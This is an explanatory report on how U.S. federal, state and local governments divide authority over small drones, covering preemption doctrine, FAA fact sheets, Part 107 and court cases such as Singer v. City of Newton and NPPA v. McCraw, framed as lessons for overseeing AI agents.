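# Lessons from drone regulation fights for overlapping AI oversight jurisdictions

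## Why do several governments claim authority over small drones?

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot aboard, controlled by a person on the ground or an onboard computer. U.S. federal law defines a small drone as one weighing less than 55 pounds, cargo included. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation safety and the use of airspace, and claims authority over drones from ground level up. States and cities also regulate drones, citing their responsibility for privacy, property and public order. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a legal study the Government Accountability Office prepared for Congress, cites FAA figures of about 1.7 million small drones outside government use in 2019. Hobbyists flew about three quarters of them.

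### Federal powers and the police power

Congress may legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it. One is commerce among the states, which Congress has relied on to regulate aviation since the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Congress leaves the detailed rules to agencies. The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces the rules of flight. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has a narrower role. It can act against a drone company that breaks its privacy promises.

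States base their claim on the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety, welfare and order that they can share with their cities. A state uses this power to criminalize spying through a bedroom window with a drone, and a city uses it to close a park to drone takeoffs. A state can also withdraw authority from its cities. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety nonprofit, reported that seven states bar their localities from making certain drone rules. Tribal governments claim authority separately, based on their inherent sovereignty.

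### How federal law displaces state law

Two levels of government can therefore each have a valid reason to regulate the same flight. When their rules conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over state and local law. Lawyers call this preemption, and they use the same term when state law displaces local law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes several forms of preemption.

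Express preemption comes from the words of a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws related to the prices, routes or services of air carriers. A state therefore could not cap the delivery fees of a drone company that holds federal authority to carry goods between states.

More often, Congress has not explicitly addressed state law, and courts infer its intent from a statute's structure and purpose. Field preemption removes all state rules on a subject, even those that match federal rules, because federal law occupies the whole field. The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2023), a fact sheet for state and local officials, treats aviation safety as such a field. On that view, a state may not license drone pilots, even if it copies the FAA's requirements. Conflict preemption is narrower. It removes a state rule that makes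 compliance with federal law impossible or obstructs that law's purposes. A state that required drones to fly above 500 feet would make compliance impossible, since the FAA generally limits them to 400 feet. A city that banned all drone flights would obstruct Congress's aim of opening the airspace to them.

Federal law may also leave states room in one direction only. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling prevents them from doing so. The terms refer to strictness, not altitude. A state could lower the FAA's 400-foot limit to 300 feet if that limit were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set tougher pollution standards. For a ceiling, the Congressional Research Service points to *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). In that case, the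 Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

A ceiling restricts states less than field preemption, which bars even state rules identical to the federal ones. Some federal statutes forbid state requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones, but the Supreme Court has interpreted two of these statutes to let states adopt identical requirements and allow injured people to sue under them.

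These categories leave much to a judge's discretion, and the starting assumption can matter a lot. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress does not displace the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". It has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in a 2000 shipping case it declined to do so because the federal government had long been active in that area. A state's lawyers can defend a limit on drone flights over back yards as a privacy law, in an area that states have traditionally governed, while the FAA's lawyers can attack the same limit as a rule about airspace, where federal regulators have long been dominant.

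The policy arguments are just as hard to reconcile. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules and trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want individual states to experiment and prefer lawmakers who are closer to their voters. They also argue that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. The case for uniform drone rules is strong for a company that wants to deliver across a metropolitan area, but weaker for a household that objects to a camera hovering outside an upstairs window.

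### Why small drones strain the division

Courts long ago settled much of how federal and state governments divide authority over manned aircraft. Federal rules dominate in flight, and states keep some authority over matters on the ground, such as where aircraft may take off and land. The same division applies to drones because they are legally aircraft. The federal definition covers any device made or used for flight, with no minimum size and no requirement for a pilot aboard.

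An early enforcement case tested whether the definition covered small drones. Raphael Pirker flew a camera drone, of a type that sold for less than $200, at the University of Virginia, and the FAA accused him of flying it so close to a person on a sidewalk that the person had to dodge. Pirker argued that the drone was a model aircraft and that the FAA did not regulate model aircraft. A judge agreed and warned that the FAA's reading could extend to paper airplanes, according to MPR News in *FAA can regulate small drones, says NTSB* (2014). The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reversed the decision in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). Congress also defines an unmanned aircraft as an aircraft.

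To keep small drones away from manned aircraft, the FAA generally limits drones to 400 feet above the ground and keeps manned aircraft at 500 feet or higher. This protects passengers, but it also confines drones to the air closest to homes and streets, where they often cause complaints that states usually handle.

Privacy is the clearest case. FAA officials told GAO that the FAA has no authority to regulate drones to protect privacy, and no comprehensive federal law covers the personal data that private parties collect. By 2010 almost every state had a "Peeping Tom" or video voyeurism law, but some states reportedly found that these laws did not always cover what drones can do. By 2019 at least 26 states had addressed drone privacy specifically. Florida, for instance, lets people sue over certain drone images of them on private property, even if the same scene was visible from a passing airplane.

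Trespass is also a matter of state law, and it raises the older question of how much of the air above a house belongs to its owner. Authority over noise is split between federal and local governments. Congress gave the FAA the power to regulate aircraft noise at its source, while cities keep their zoning powers. If residents dislike the sound of delivery drones, their city may be able to influence where the drones take off but not how loud they are.

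The wording of the aviation statutes adds to the uncertainty. Congress gave the FAA control of the "navigable airspace", which it defined as the air above the minimum safe altitudes that the FAA sets by regulation. The FAA has set no minimum for drones. Transportation Department officials told GAO that the minimum is zero feet, or "the blades of grass". Some state and local governments answer that Congress has distinguished the navigable airspace from other airspace since 1926, and that the distinction would mean little if federal control extended to the ground. Another provision, in the U.S. Code's *Sovereignty and use of airspace* (2021), declares that the federal government has "exclusive sovereignty" over the nation's airspace, but the same officials conceded that this language excludes foreign nations and does not expressly exclude state powers.

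### The federal framework from 1958 to 2024

Congress built the modern federal system around manned aviation. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the agency that became the FAA and put it in charge of aviation safety. The National Academies' *Evolving Law on Airport Implications by Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) reproduces a letter from the House report on the act, in which a senior aviation official urged that "one agency of government, and one agency alone" issue safety regulations. Many federal courts have since read the act in a similar way, treating aviation safety as a field where federal law preempts state law.

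In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress directed the Department of Transportation to plan the safe integration of civil drones into the national airspace. Congress did not specify how far the coming federal rules would displace state law, nor did it require the FAA to consider privacy. For the next few years, the FAA relied mainly on guidance and existing aviation regulations. Many commercial operators grew frustrated with the wait, and several state legislatures acted before the new federal rules arrived.

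The FAA issued its main drone rules, known as Part 107, in June 2016. They cover non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds; hobbyists may instead follow a separate set of conditions that Congress wrote. The FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations (Part 107)* (2020) lists the principal limits:

- The drone must stay within the unaided sight of the pilot or a visual observer.
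- It may fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground, or 400 feet from a structure, and no faster than 100 miles per hour.
- A pilot may fly only one drone at a time and needs a remote pilot certificate, with a minimum age of 16, or the direct supervision of someone who holds one.
- The operator must register each drone, and must get permission from air traffic control to fly in controlled airspace.

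The original rules also barred flights at night and over people not involved in the flight. The FAA relaxed both restrictions in 2021, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens in *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Operators can request case-by-case permission, called a waiver, to depart from most of the limits, usually with conditions. Unlike an airliner, a small drone doesn't need a federal airworthiness certificate; the pilot is responsible for checking that it is safe.

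The FAA chose not to include a preemption clause in Part 107. According to the National Academies, the agency reasoned that each state law would need its own analysis, and that state or local governments might be best placed to address some matters, including privacy. That choice was defensible for a new technology, but state legislators could not tell from Part 107 what their states were free to regulate.

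Congress did not settle who has authority at low altitude either. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, it made it an unfair and deceptive practice for a commercial drone operator to violate its own privacy policy, and it asked GAO to study the division of authority. GAO reported in 2020 that the basic questions still open included whether Congress had meant to preempt state rules at low altitude, and whether it even had the constitutional power to regulate every non-commercial flight over private land within a single state.

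In the 2024 reauthorization act, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, in which the operator cannot see the drone unaided. The agency had another 16 months to complete the rules. It missed the first deadline by almost a year, publishing its proposal, Part 108, in August 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on December 3, 2026 that the final rule, due four days later, was still under White House review. These flights are likely to intensify the dispute over jurisdiction, since drones in a delivery network would pass over far more homes and city boundaries than a drone that its operator must keep in view.

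### The growth of state drone laws

State legislatures took up drone bills before the federal rules were in place. The National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of those legislatures, began counting the bills early. *Drone Laws in the States* (Reagan, 2014) reported its figures for 2013, and StateScoop's *States have enacted dozens of drone laws since 2013* (2016) reported those for 2015. *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (2026), from the public affairs firm Stateside, gives a more recent count, which may use a different method.

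| Year | States considering drone measures | States enacting them | Measures enacted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 43 | 13 | 16 | Reagan |
| 2015 | 45 | 17 | 23 | StateScoop |
| 2016 | at least 38 | 18 | 32 | National Academies |
| 2026, to June | 38 | 23 | not stated | Stateside |

The FAA counted at least 44 states that had enacted drone laws by July 2023. GAO counted 46 for 2019, but it included resolutions and executive orders.

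The totals overstate the conflict with Washington. Many of these laws concern matters such as smuggling into prisons or the use of drones by police, which the FAA does not claim for itself. Some states want more drone flights and have stopped their cities from restricting them. Alaska bars its own aviation authorities from adopting rules that contradict or duplicate federal ones. The serious disputes come from a smaller group of state and local laws that restrict where or how high operators may fly. Among these, the Flight Safety Foundation reported at least 17 local ordinances against flying over large gatherings and at least 13 that require a permit to fly in some areas.

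### From drones to AI agents

Similar questions now arise for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, through software or a machine, with limited human direction. The developer builds an AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use; a single company may do both. One agent might steer a delivery robot along a city sidewalk, while another books and pays for travel online. The developer, the deployer and the people an agent affects may all be in different states, and some states have already passed AI laws. American governments have more than a decade of experience with drones, a new technology that several of them claim the right to regulate. The question is how much of that experience can guide federal, state and local governments in dividing oversight of AI agents, and how much is peculiar to aviation.

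## Which drone rules does the FAA say states and cities may make?

The FAA says states and cities may make drone rules about privacy, trespass, policing and land use, but not about the safety of flight or the efficient use of airspace. Its fullest explanation of this position is the *Updated Fact Sheet (2023) on State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft*, which its lawyers and those of its parent department, the U.S. Department of Transportation, issued in July 2023 for officials considering drone laws. Much of the fact sheet consists of examples of laws that federal law would preempt and laws that would probably survive.

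### Authority over subjects, not altitudes

The FAA divides authority over drones by subject. It claims exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at every altitude, starting at the ground, but accepts that states may regulate drones in flight for other reasons. The FAA writes that its exclusive jurisdiction covers "certain regulatory fields, not … certain airspace". Some bills in Congress have proposed dividing authority by altitude instead, giving states the air below, say, 200 feet.

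Under the FAA's position, a city may not write collision rules for drones, even for flights ten feet above a lawn, but a state may punish someone who uses a drone to harass hunters, whatever the drone's altitude.

The FAA takes this division from manned aviation. In *Skysign International v. Honolulu* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld local restrictions on aerial advertising. The judges agreed that Congress alone regulates aviation safety, but they did not think it had barred every state rule that applies in the navigable airspace.

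### How the FAA tests a law

The FAA first looks at the purpose of a state or local law. If the purpose is aviation safety or airspace efficiency, federal law preempts it. The FAA's examples include pilot licensing, mandatory safety training, rules on drone markings, local traffic control systems for drones, and requirements for geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of set areas). An altitude limit is also preempted if its purpose is to protect people on the ground from accidents.

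If a law has some other aim, the FAA asks whether it impairs drones' reasonable use of the airspace. That depends mainly on whether the law makes flying less safe and how much it keeps drones from using or crossing the airspace. A city cannot ban drones everywhere to protect privacy, but it could probably ban them at low altitude over parks or schools. It could probably do the same over an open-air water treatment plant for security reasons, as long as delivery drones could still pass above. A law that passes this test must still not conflict with FAA regulations.

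The FAA also distinguishes between how people use drones and where they fly them, though this is more a rule of thumb than a separate test. Laws against spying, smuggling or disturbing wildlife are more likely to survive than laws that close off airspace. The FAA adds that a city might not need a new law, because many existing laws against such conduct already apply to drone users. Cities can generally also decide where drones take off and land and where their operators stand.

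The word "impair" is likely to cause the most argument, according to *New FAA Fact Sheet Clears the Air on Local Drone Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, which helped develop a drone industry campaign on state and local rules. The FAA does not say how much impairment is too much. A low-altitude limit over one park leaves plenty of room to fly, but if a city adds similar limits over every school, hospital and playground, a drone may have few practical routes left. The FAA does not explain how to judge the combined effect.

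The purpose of a law can be just as hard to determine, because legislators often have several. In September 2026 California enacted AB 2113, which prohibits drone flights within 400 feet of amusement parks and of outdoor ticketed events at venues that hold 1,000 people or more. The fine is $500. The law's findings describe drones as an "evolving risk to public safety" (CalMatters, *AB 2113*, 2026). Assembly Member Tina McKinnor, who introduced the bill, gave the same purpose in a statement (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2113*, 2026). She also said the bill would protect the intellectual property of concerts (Magill, *California Passes 400-Foot Drone Restriction for Concerts, Raising FAA Pre-Emption Questions*, 2026).

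Which of these purposes the law serves could decide whether federal law preempts it. A safety rule about where drones may fly belongs on the FAA's list of preempted laws, while a measure against unauthorized filming looks more like the FAA's example of a low-altitude limit over a school. Mickey Osterreicher, a lawyer for the National Press Photographers Association, told Magill that the law would close airspace the FAA had left open, even to journalists who follow Part 107. Katie Inman, an aviation lawyer who declined to discuss AB 2113, said that such questions depend on a law's purpose and added, "It's not a clear line."

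A judge does not have to accept a legislature's stated purpose. Still, the FAA's approach gives legislators a reason to play down safety and cite privacy or property instead, even though safety may be what worries their voters most.

### Extra protection for air carriers

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 gives some drone companies a defense against state law that hobbyists lack. Congress passed the act to let competition determine fares and routes. It bars state laws related to an air carrier's prices, routes or services, including laws that refer to these matters directly and, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, laws that have a "significant impact" on them.

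An air carrier here means a company with the department's economic authority to provide interstate or foreign air transportation. A drone delivery company can qualify, and Jones Day's *FAA Updates Its Stance on Preemption of State and Local Drone Laws*, another law firm's summary, uses delivery drones as its example. A hobbyist doesn't have this authority, and a wedding photographer or roof inspector, who flies for pay but carries nothing for customers, normally doesn't either. The FAA's own summary is less precise because it refers to "commercial" operators in general.

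As a result, the same law can bind one drone operator and not another. Suppose a county prohibits flights below 300 feet over its parks to protect visitors' privacy. The county could probably enforce this against a hobbyist, but if a delivery company showed that the detours significantly affect its routes, federal law would preempt the rule as applied to that company, even though the county's purpose was legitimate. Residents may find this odd, since a delivery company is likely to fly over their neighborhood far more often than a hobbyist.

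California's legislators avoided much of this problem in AB 2113. They exempted commercial operators with FAA authorization to fly beyond visual line of sight, a group that would include many delivery companies. Those operators still need the venue's permission to film an event for distribution.

### Six invented laws

The six hypothetical city laws below illustrate the tests. Each result is based on the FAA's reasoning, and a court could disagree.

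| Invented local law | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No drone flights anywhere in the city, to protect privacy | Preempted | Drones could not use or cross the city's airspace |
| No flights below 150 feet over a school, to protect pupils' privacy | Allowed | The aim is not safety, and drones can pass above |
| Every drone pilot needs a city license | Preempted | Pilot qualifications are part of aviation safety |
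| No takeoffs or landings in a downtown park | Allowed | The rule governs the ground |
| No using a drone to film people through their windows | Allowed | The rule governs conduct |
| A delivery company may lease a drone route above a city road | Preempted | The city would be allocating airspace |

The citywide ban fails because it impairs the use of the airspace and obstructs the federal goal of integrating drones, which is why a federal judge struck down similar rules in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017). Cities still consider such rules. TechSpot's *Drones could be banned over most public spaces in this Colorado city* (2026) describes a draft ordinance in Wheat Ridge, Colorado, where a council member had seen a drone hover outside an office window for about three minutes. The draft would restrict flights over most of the city by requiring the city manager's written permission to fly over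 streets, parks and other city property, and the owner's permission to fly over private property.

Whether a city may limit drone flights over a school depends on its reason. If the city council said it was worried about drones falling on children, the limit would be a safety rule and federal law would preempt it, even though a limit meant to protect privacy would restrict the same flights. An air carrier might also challenge the privacy limit under the Airline Deregulation Act, but a limit over a single school is unlikely to significantly affect the carrier's routes.

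The licensing law fails under field preemption, even if it matches the FAA's own requirements. To support this view, the FAA has cited *French v. Pan Am Express* (1989), in which a federal appeals court refused to apply a Rhode Island statute to airline pilots. The court reasoned that pilot fitness needed a single national system.

A local ban on drone takeoffs is legally safe for a single park but may not be for a whole city. *New FAA Fact Sheet Clears the Air on Local Drone Regulation* argues that a citywide takeoff ban effectively bans flight, since battery-powered drones cannot travel far, and that the FAA made local power over takeoffs sound broader than it is. The FAA also supplies "No Drone Zone" signs for local governments to post. The signs apply only to takeoffs and landings, so a drone launched from across the street may still fly over a park with a sign.

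State law can also block a local rule that the FAA would accept. According to the Arizona House of Representatives, cities in that state may not regulate the ownership or operation of drones unless another law authorizes them to. An Arizona city would therefore need that authorization to pass even the filming law. California has a similar law at the state level, which makes it a misdemeanor to use a drone to look into certain private spaces with intent to invade someone's privacy.

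According to the FAA, federal law would preempt state and local laws that designate drone "highways" or lease air rights above roads for drones. This may surprise a city that owns the road. Under the FAA's reasoning, the city could still choose a site on the ground where a company's drones could take off.

### From consultation to preemption

The FAA was less direct in its first fact sheet, published on December 17, 2015, before Part 107 existed. The text appears in sUAS News' *FAA Issues Fact Sheet on State and Local UAS Laws*. Pilots had reported 780 suspected drones in 2015 through August, up from 238 in all of 2014. The FAA warned that if many towns wrote their own flight rules, a "patchwork quilt" would make it harder to keep air traffic safe and efficient. It took the argument from *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), in which the Supreme Court rejected a city's night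 curfew on jets.

But the FAA did not plainly tell states that federal law would preempt their flight rules. It recommended "consultation" on laws such as altitude limits, flight path restrictions and citywide bans. Rules requiring safety equipment or training were the only ones on that list that it said federal law would probably preempt. It also wrote that states could not require drone registration "without first obtaining FAA approval", which suggested that the agency could agree to some state rules. A state official might reasonably have expected to work out drone rules with the FAA.

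In a firmer statement in 2018, the FAA claimed exclusive authority over flight paths and altitudes and left land use, zoning and privacy to state and local governments, according to AVweb's *FAA Asserts Drone Authority*. McNabb (2018), in *The FAA Stance on State Drone Regulation*, called the agency's repeated efforts to limit the spread of local drone laws "somewhat unsuccessful".

In 2023 the FAA moved flight restrictions for safety or efficiency to a list of laws that federal law would preempt. It also wrote in a footnote that some readers had wrongly taken its earlier advice about consultation to mean that field preemption did not apply to state and local drone laws. Officials may still ask the FAA about a draft law, but these discussions cannot change what federal law preempts and do not amount to "co-regulation".

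The footnote is partly fair. The sUAS News copy of the 2015 text quotes at length from *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007), in which a federal appeals court held that federal law occupies the entire field of aviation safety. But the FAA's claim did grow, from "regulatory authority" over aviation safety in 2015 to exclusive authority over both aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace in 2023.

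The FAA has softened its position on some state and local drone rules. It now accepts state registration of drones if the requirement is purely administrative, and some low-altitude limits over sensitive places. It also accepts laws against flying so low over someone's property that the drone substantially interferes with the owner's use of it. In 2020, the agency had declined to give GAO its position on property rights in the air.

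### What weight does the fact sheet carry?

The U.S. Department of Transportation calls the fact sheet "a guide". It is not a regulation, and it does not by itself cancel any state or local law. If a city keeps a rule that the FAA considers preempted, someone has to challenge the rule in court, where a judge decides what Congress intended.

The judge does not have to adopt the FAA's view. The Supreme Court said in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that agencies have no special authority to pronounce on preemption unless Congress gives it to them, and that the weight of an agency's view depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous. Because consistency affects how much weight the FAA's view gets, the change in wording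 since 2015 could matter. A city's lawyers could present it as a change of position, and the FAA's lawyers could point to the footnote in reply.

A city attorney who finds a draft ordinance on the FAA's list has good reason to expect a lawsuit. Legislatures have still passed new restrictions. In October 2026, DroneLife's *FAA preemption* page reported concern among drone operators about new laws in California, Arizona and Alabama.

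A more basic objection is that the FAA defines the limits of its own power. It has chosen meanings for two terms that give it more authority. It reads "navigable airspace" as extending down to the ground. Congress also told the agency to integrate drones into the "national airspace system" but did not define that term, GAO notes, so the FAA uses a definition from its own glossary for pilots and controllers.

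The FAA replies that its authority comes from Congress. Officials told GAO that one statute directs the agency to write safety rules for "air commerce", a term with no minimum altitude, and that another directs it to protect people and property on the ground. Some states and legal commentators argue that the second statute concerns flights in the navigable airspace and does not extend the FAA's power below it.

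The FAA's case is stronger on safety than on efficiency. Courts have repeatedly described aviation safety as an exclusively federal field, and a low-flying drone can endanger a helicopter as well as people on the ground. But the *Montalvo* judges acknowledged that Congress might not have occupied all of air commerce. The manned aviation cases the FAA cites mostly concerned airlines, airports and air ambulances, so a judge could doubt how far they apply to a hobbyist's drone over a back yard.

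The Department of Transportation had set up a group of lawyers in 2017 to write a "unified legal position" on these questions. In 2020 officials expected the group to report within months, but the new fact sheet came out almost three years later. GAO took no position on who was right and found that only one federal court had decided a drone preemption dispute on its merits.

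## What happened when drone laws were challenged in court?

In the few cases so far, drone operators have defeated broad local bans but lost challenges to narrower state laws. The only federal ruling on the merits that GAO found in 2020 concerned a rule in Newton, a city near Boston, that required permission for nearly every drone flight. A federal appeals court later upheld a Texas law that banned low drone flights over prisons, refineries and stadiums. In Michigan, operators relied mainly on a state law that forbids counties and cities to regulate drones.

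### A near-total ban in Newton

Newton's city council began discussing drones in August 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy. In December 2016 it passed an ordinance covering drones under 55 pounds, with a $50 fine after a first warning. Michael Singer, a resident who owned several drones and held an FAA pilot certificate, sued the city over four provisions:

- Owners had to register every drone with the city clerk.
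- Pilots needed the landowner's permission to fly below 400 feet over private property.
- Pilots needed the city's permission to fly over city property at any height.
- No one could fly a drone beyond the operator's line of sight.

In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), the two sides largely agreed on the facts, so they let a federal trial judge, William Young, decide the case without a trial. Young first rejected Singer's broadest argument, that federal law occupies the whole field of drone regulation. He concluded from what the FAA wrote about privacy when it issued Part 107 that the agency expected some local rules. He also rejected Newton's claim that the same passage gave cities permission to regulate drones alongside the FAA. In his view, a court had to compare each local rule with federal law and look for a conflict.

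Newton gave no specific reply to Singer's arguments about conflict, and it lost on all four provisions.

Newton argued that a city could require hobbyists to register model aircraft because a federal appeals court had ruled earlier in 2017 that the FAA could not. But Newton's rule covered every drone, including the commercial ones that the FAA already registered. Young relied on the FAA's 2015 fact sheet and noted that Newton had not obtained the agency's approval. The FAA has since relaxed its position on registration, which weakens this part of the decision.

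The city-property rule had no altitude limit, so it covered navigable airspace, which was enough for Young to strike it down. Together with the private-property rule, it also required pilots to get a landowner's consent everywhere in Newton. Pilots could not avoid the private-property rule by flying higher, because the FAA barred them from flying above 400 feet. Young called the result a "wholesale ban" and found that it obstructed Congress's 2012 instruction to integrate drones into the national airspace.

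The line-of-sight rule was closer to federal law but stricter, because it lacked Part 107's provisions for visual observers and waivers. Young saw it as a safety rule because it tried to regulate how pilots fly. He discussed it under conflict preemption, but the precedents he cited, including *French v. Pan Am Express*, were field preemption cases. Although he had refused to treat all drone regulation as a federal field, he came close to treating the safety of drone flight as one.

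The rest of the ordinance, including bans on using drones for surveillance and on interfering with manned aircraft, survived because Singer had not challenged it. Young did not say whether these bans were valid. Singer might also have defeated the ban on interfering with manned aircraft, which looks like a safety rule. Young also said Newton could redraft the ordinance. The city appealed but withdrew its appeal in December 2017, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

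### Limits over listed sites in Texas

Texas passed its drone law in 2013 and expanded it in 2017. Its no-fly provisions make it a crime to fly a drone below 400 feet over a prison, a sports venue with more than 30,000 seats, or critical infrastructure such as a refinery or power plant. Its surveillance provisions make it a crime to photograph a person or private property from a drone "with the intent to conduct surveillance". The surveillance provisions have at least 21 exemptions, including academic research and military exercises, but none for the press.

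Two press associations and a freelance journalist, Joseph Pappalardo, sued Texas officials in 2019, saying that a state law was keeping journalists from using drones. In 2018 a police officer had told Guillermo Calzada, who was photographing an apartment fire for a San Antonio newspaper, that his pictures broke the law and that he would break it again by publishing them. Another photographer, Brandon Wade, said he had lost thousands of dollars in work. The state police had never enforced the law. One county prosecutor had brought a single case, against a person who had secretly photographed a neighbor, according to the prosecutor's lawyer.

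In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2020), the plaintiffs made their preemption claim only against Texas's no-fly provisions. They cited *Singer* and argued that, given the FAA's 400-foot limit, Texas had left them no usable airspace over the listed sites. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claim. Judge Robert Pitman wrote that Newton had restricted flights over all public and private land, while Texas had restricted them only over certain structures. He did not think the Texas restrictions were broad enough to interfere with the integration of drones into the national airspace.

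Pitman also rejected the plaintiffs' argument about uniformity. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act after fatal collisions between civil and military aircraft following separate flight rules, but the plaintiffs had not shown that keeping small drones away from a refinery created a similar danger.

The journalists' free-speech claims fared better at first. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2022), both sides asked for judgment without a trial, and Pitman held that the no-fly and surveillance provisions violated the First Amendment and were unconstitutionally vague. He barred the officials from enforcing them. *The Dallas Morning News* then dropped its policy against drone photography.

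In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed him. Its final opinion, by Judge Don Willett (2024), replaced one that the same three judges had issued in 2023. Willett held that the no-fly provisions did not raise a free-speech question because they restricted flight, not expression. He noted that the First Amendment gives nobody a right to enter the White House without permission, even though that restriction also makes it harder to gather news.

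The surveillance provisions did raise a free-speech question, because the Constitution gives filming some protection. Pitman had applied the strictest constitutional test, partly because an official would have to look at an image to decide whether it was legal. After his ruling, the Supreme Court held in a billboard case that a law does not regulate content merely because someone must read a sign to apply it. Willett therefore used a more lenient test, which asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. He found that the Texas law passed because it protects privacy, allows drone photography of public property, and restricts only how someone takes a picture, since a photographer could legally take the same picture from a helicopter.

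The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the law was too vague, because the plaintiffs faced no imminent prosecution. This leaves news photographers unsure whether the no-fly provisions for infrastructure and stadiums apply to them. Those provisions exempt flights for a "commercial purpose" that follow FAA rules, but the law does not define the phrase. If selling pictures to a newspaper counts as commercial, many photojournalists have always been exempt.

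Willett agreed with Pitman on preemption but went further. He pointed out that the FAA had declined to put a preemption clause in Part 107. He also cited the FAA's 2023 fact sheet, which accepts some low-altitude limits over critical infrastructure, and concluded that the fact sheet expressly permitted the Texas rules. He wrote that the FAA "has never pursued" national uniformity or exclusive federal control of drone regulation.

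That last statement is hard to reconcile with the exclusive authority the FAA claims in the fact sheet he cited. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments*, called his interpretation a misreading and warned that other courts might repeat it. The firm had taken a side in the case. According to its own *Texas District Court Strikes Down State Drone Law on First Amendment Grounds*, it had filed a brief for two drone and electronics trade groups that opposed dismissing the preemption claim.

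Wiley Rein still has a point, because the FAA's example assumes that drones can fly above the restricted air. A drone that must stay below 400 feet has to go around a site that Texas has closed up to 400 feet. Willett also applied the fact sheet only to critical infrastructure, although the no-fly provisions cover stadiums too. Pitman's reasoning supports the same result better, because it depends on how little of the Texas airspace the law closes. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

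### Why did Newton lose and Texas win?

The laws differed most clearly in how much airspace they closed. A pilot in Texas could fly around a refinery, but a pilot in Newton could not fly anywhere without someone's consent. Newton also regulated registration and piloting, which the FAA regulates in detail, while the Texas provisions only restricted flights over particular places.

The judges also started from different assumptions. Newton accepted that aviation is traditionally a federal subject, and one of its own committees had reported that federal law kept cities from regulating commercial drones. Young could therefore find preemption without looking for a clear statement from Congress. Willett treated the Texas law as an exercise of the police power, so he presumed that Congress had not displaced it. Young also had to follow *French*, a decision of the appeals court above him, whereas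 the Fifth Circuit had found some state safety rules preempted but had never held that federal law occupies all of aviation safety.

The quality of the arguments may also have affected the outcomes. Newton barely contested the conflict claims, while the challengers in Texas fell short because Pitman found that they had not shown any effect on aviation safety. A challenger with evidence that a no-fly zone pushed drones into the path of helicopters might have done better.

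Neither decision defines how much airspace a state may close before its law becomes too broad. In 2017, Texas added drilling sites and animal feeding operations to its list of critical infrastructure, along with the prisons and stadiums. If the state kept adding sites, its law would at some point resemble Newton's.

### When state law blocks local drone rules

Drone operators in Michigan could make a simpler argument. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 259.305* (2016), which took effect in April 2017, bars local governments from regulating the ownership or operation of drones unless another statute expressly authorizes them to, though they may make rules for their own use of drones. Under such a law, a judge mainly has to decide whether the local government regulated drones without authorization, rather than where navigable airspace begins or whether a city was really worried about privacy.

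At least ten states have these laws: Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Maryland, Michigan, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. The Flight Safety Foundation reported seven. The exceptions differ from state to state. In states without such a law, an operator who objects to a city's rule must usually rely on federal law, as Singer did.

The first important Michigan case came from Genesee County, which includes Flint. Police arrested drone operator Jason Harrison for allegedly breaking the county's rules against flying drones over its parks. His side's lawyer, Dean Greenblatt, said in an interview for *Drone Operators vs. University of Michigan* (Magill, 2024) that police handcuffed Harrison and put him in a police car. The Michigan Coalition of Drone Operators sued the county. On February 10, 2020, Judge Joseph Farah of the Genesee Circuit Court, a trial court, ordered the county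 to stop enforcing its drone ordinance.

The county first tried to keep part of its policy by allowing drones in its parks except in several no-fly zones, which Greenblatt said violated the order. On February 13, after the parks commissioners met with their lawyer, the county dropped the zones and allowed any flight that complied with state and federal law. MLive's *Injunction Opens Park Airspace to Drones in Michigan County* (2020) reported that county officials were still worried about other park visitors. The ruling applied only in Genesee County, although the coalition had predicted a "nationwide impact", and the case seems to have ended in the trial court without an appeal.

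The appellate decision in this dispute comes from a case in another county, Ottawa, on Lake Michigan. Ottawa County required written permission to fly drones in its parks, banned them within 500 feet of its jail and within 20 feet of three courthouses, and required a permit to record people on county property. The coalition sued in 2021. The county replied that other statutes gave it power to manage its parks and protect its buildings, and that it could not keep the jail secure without drone rules.

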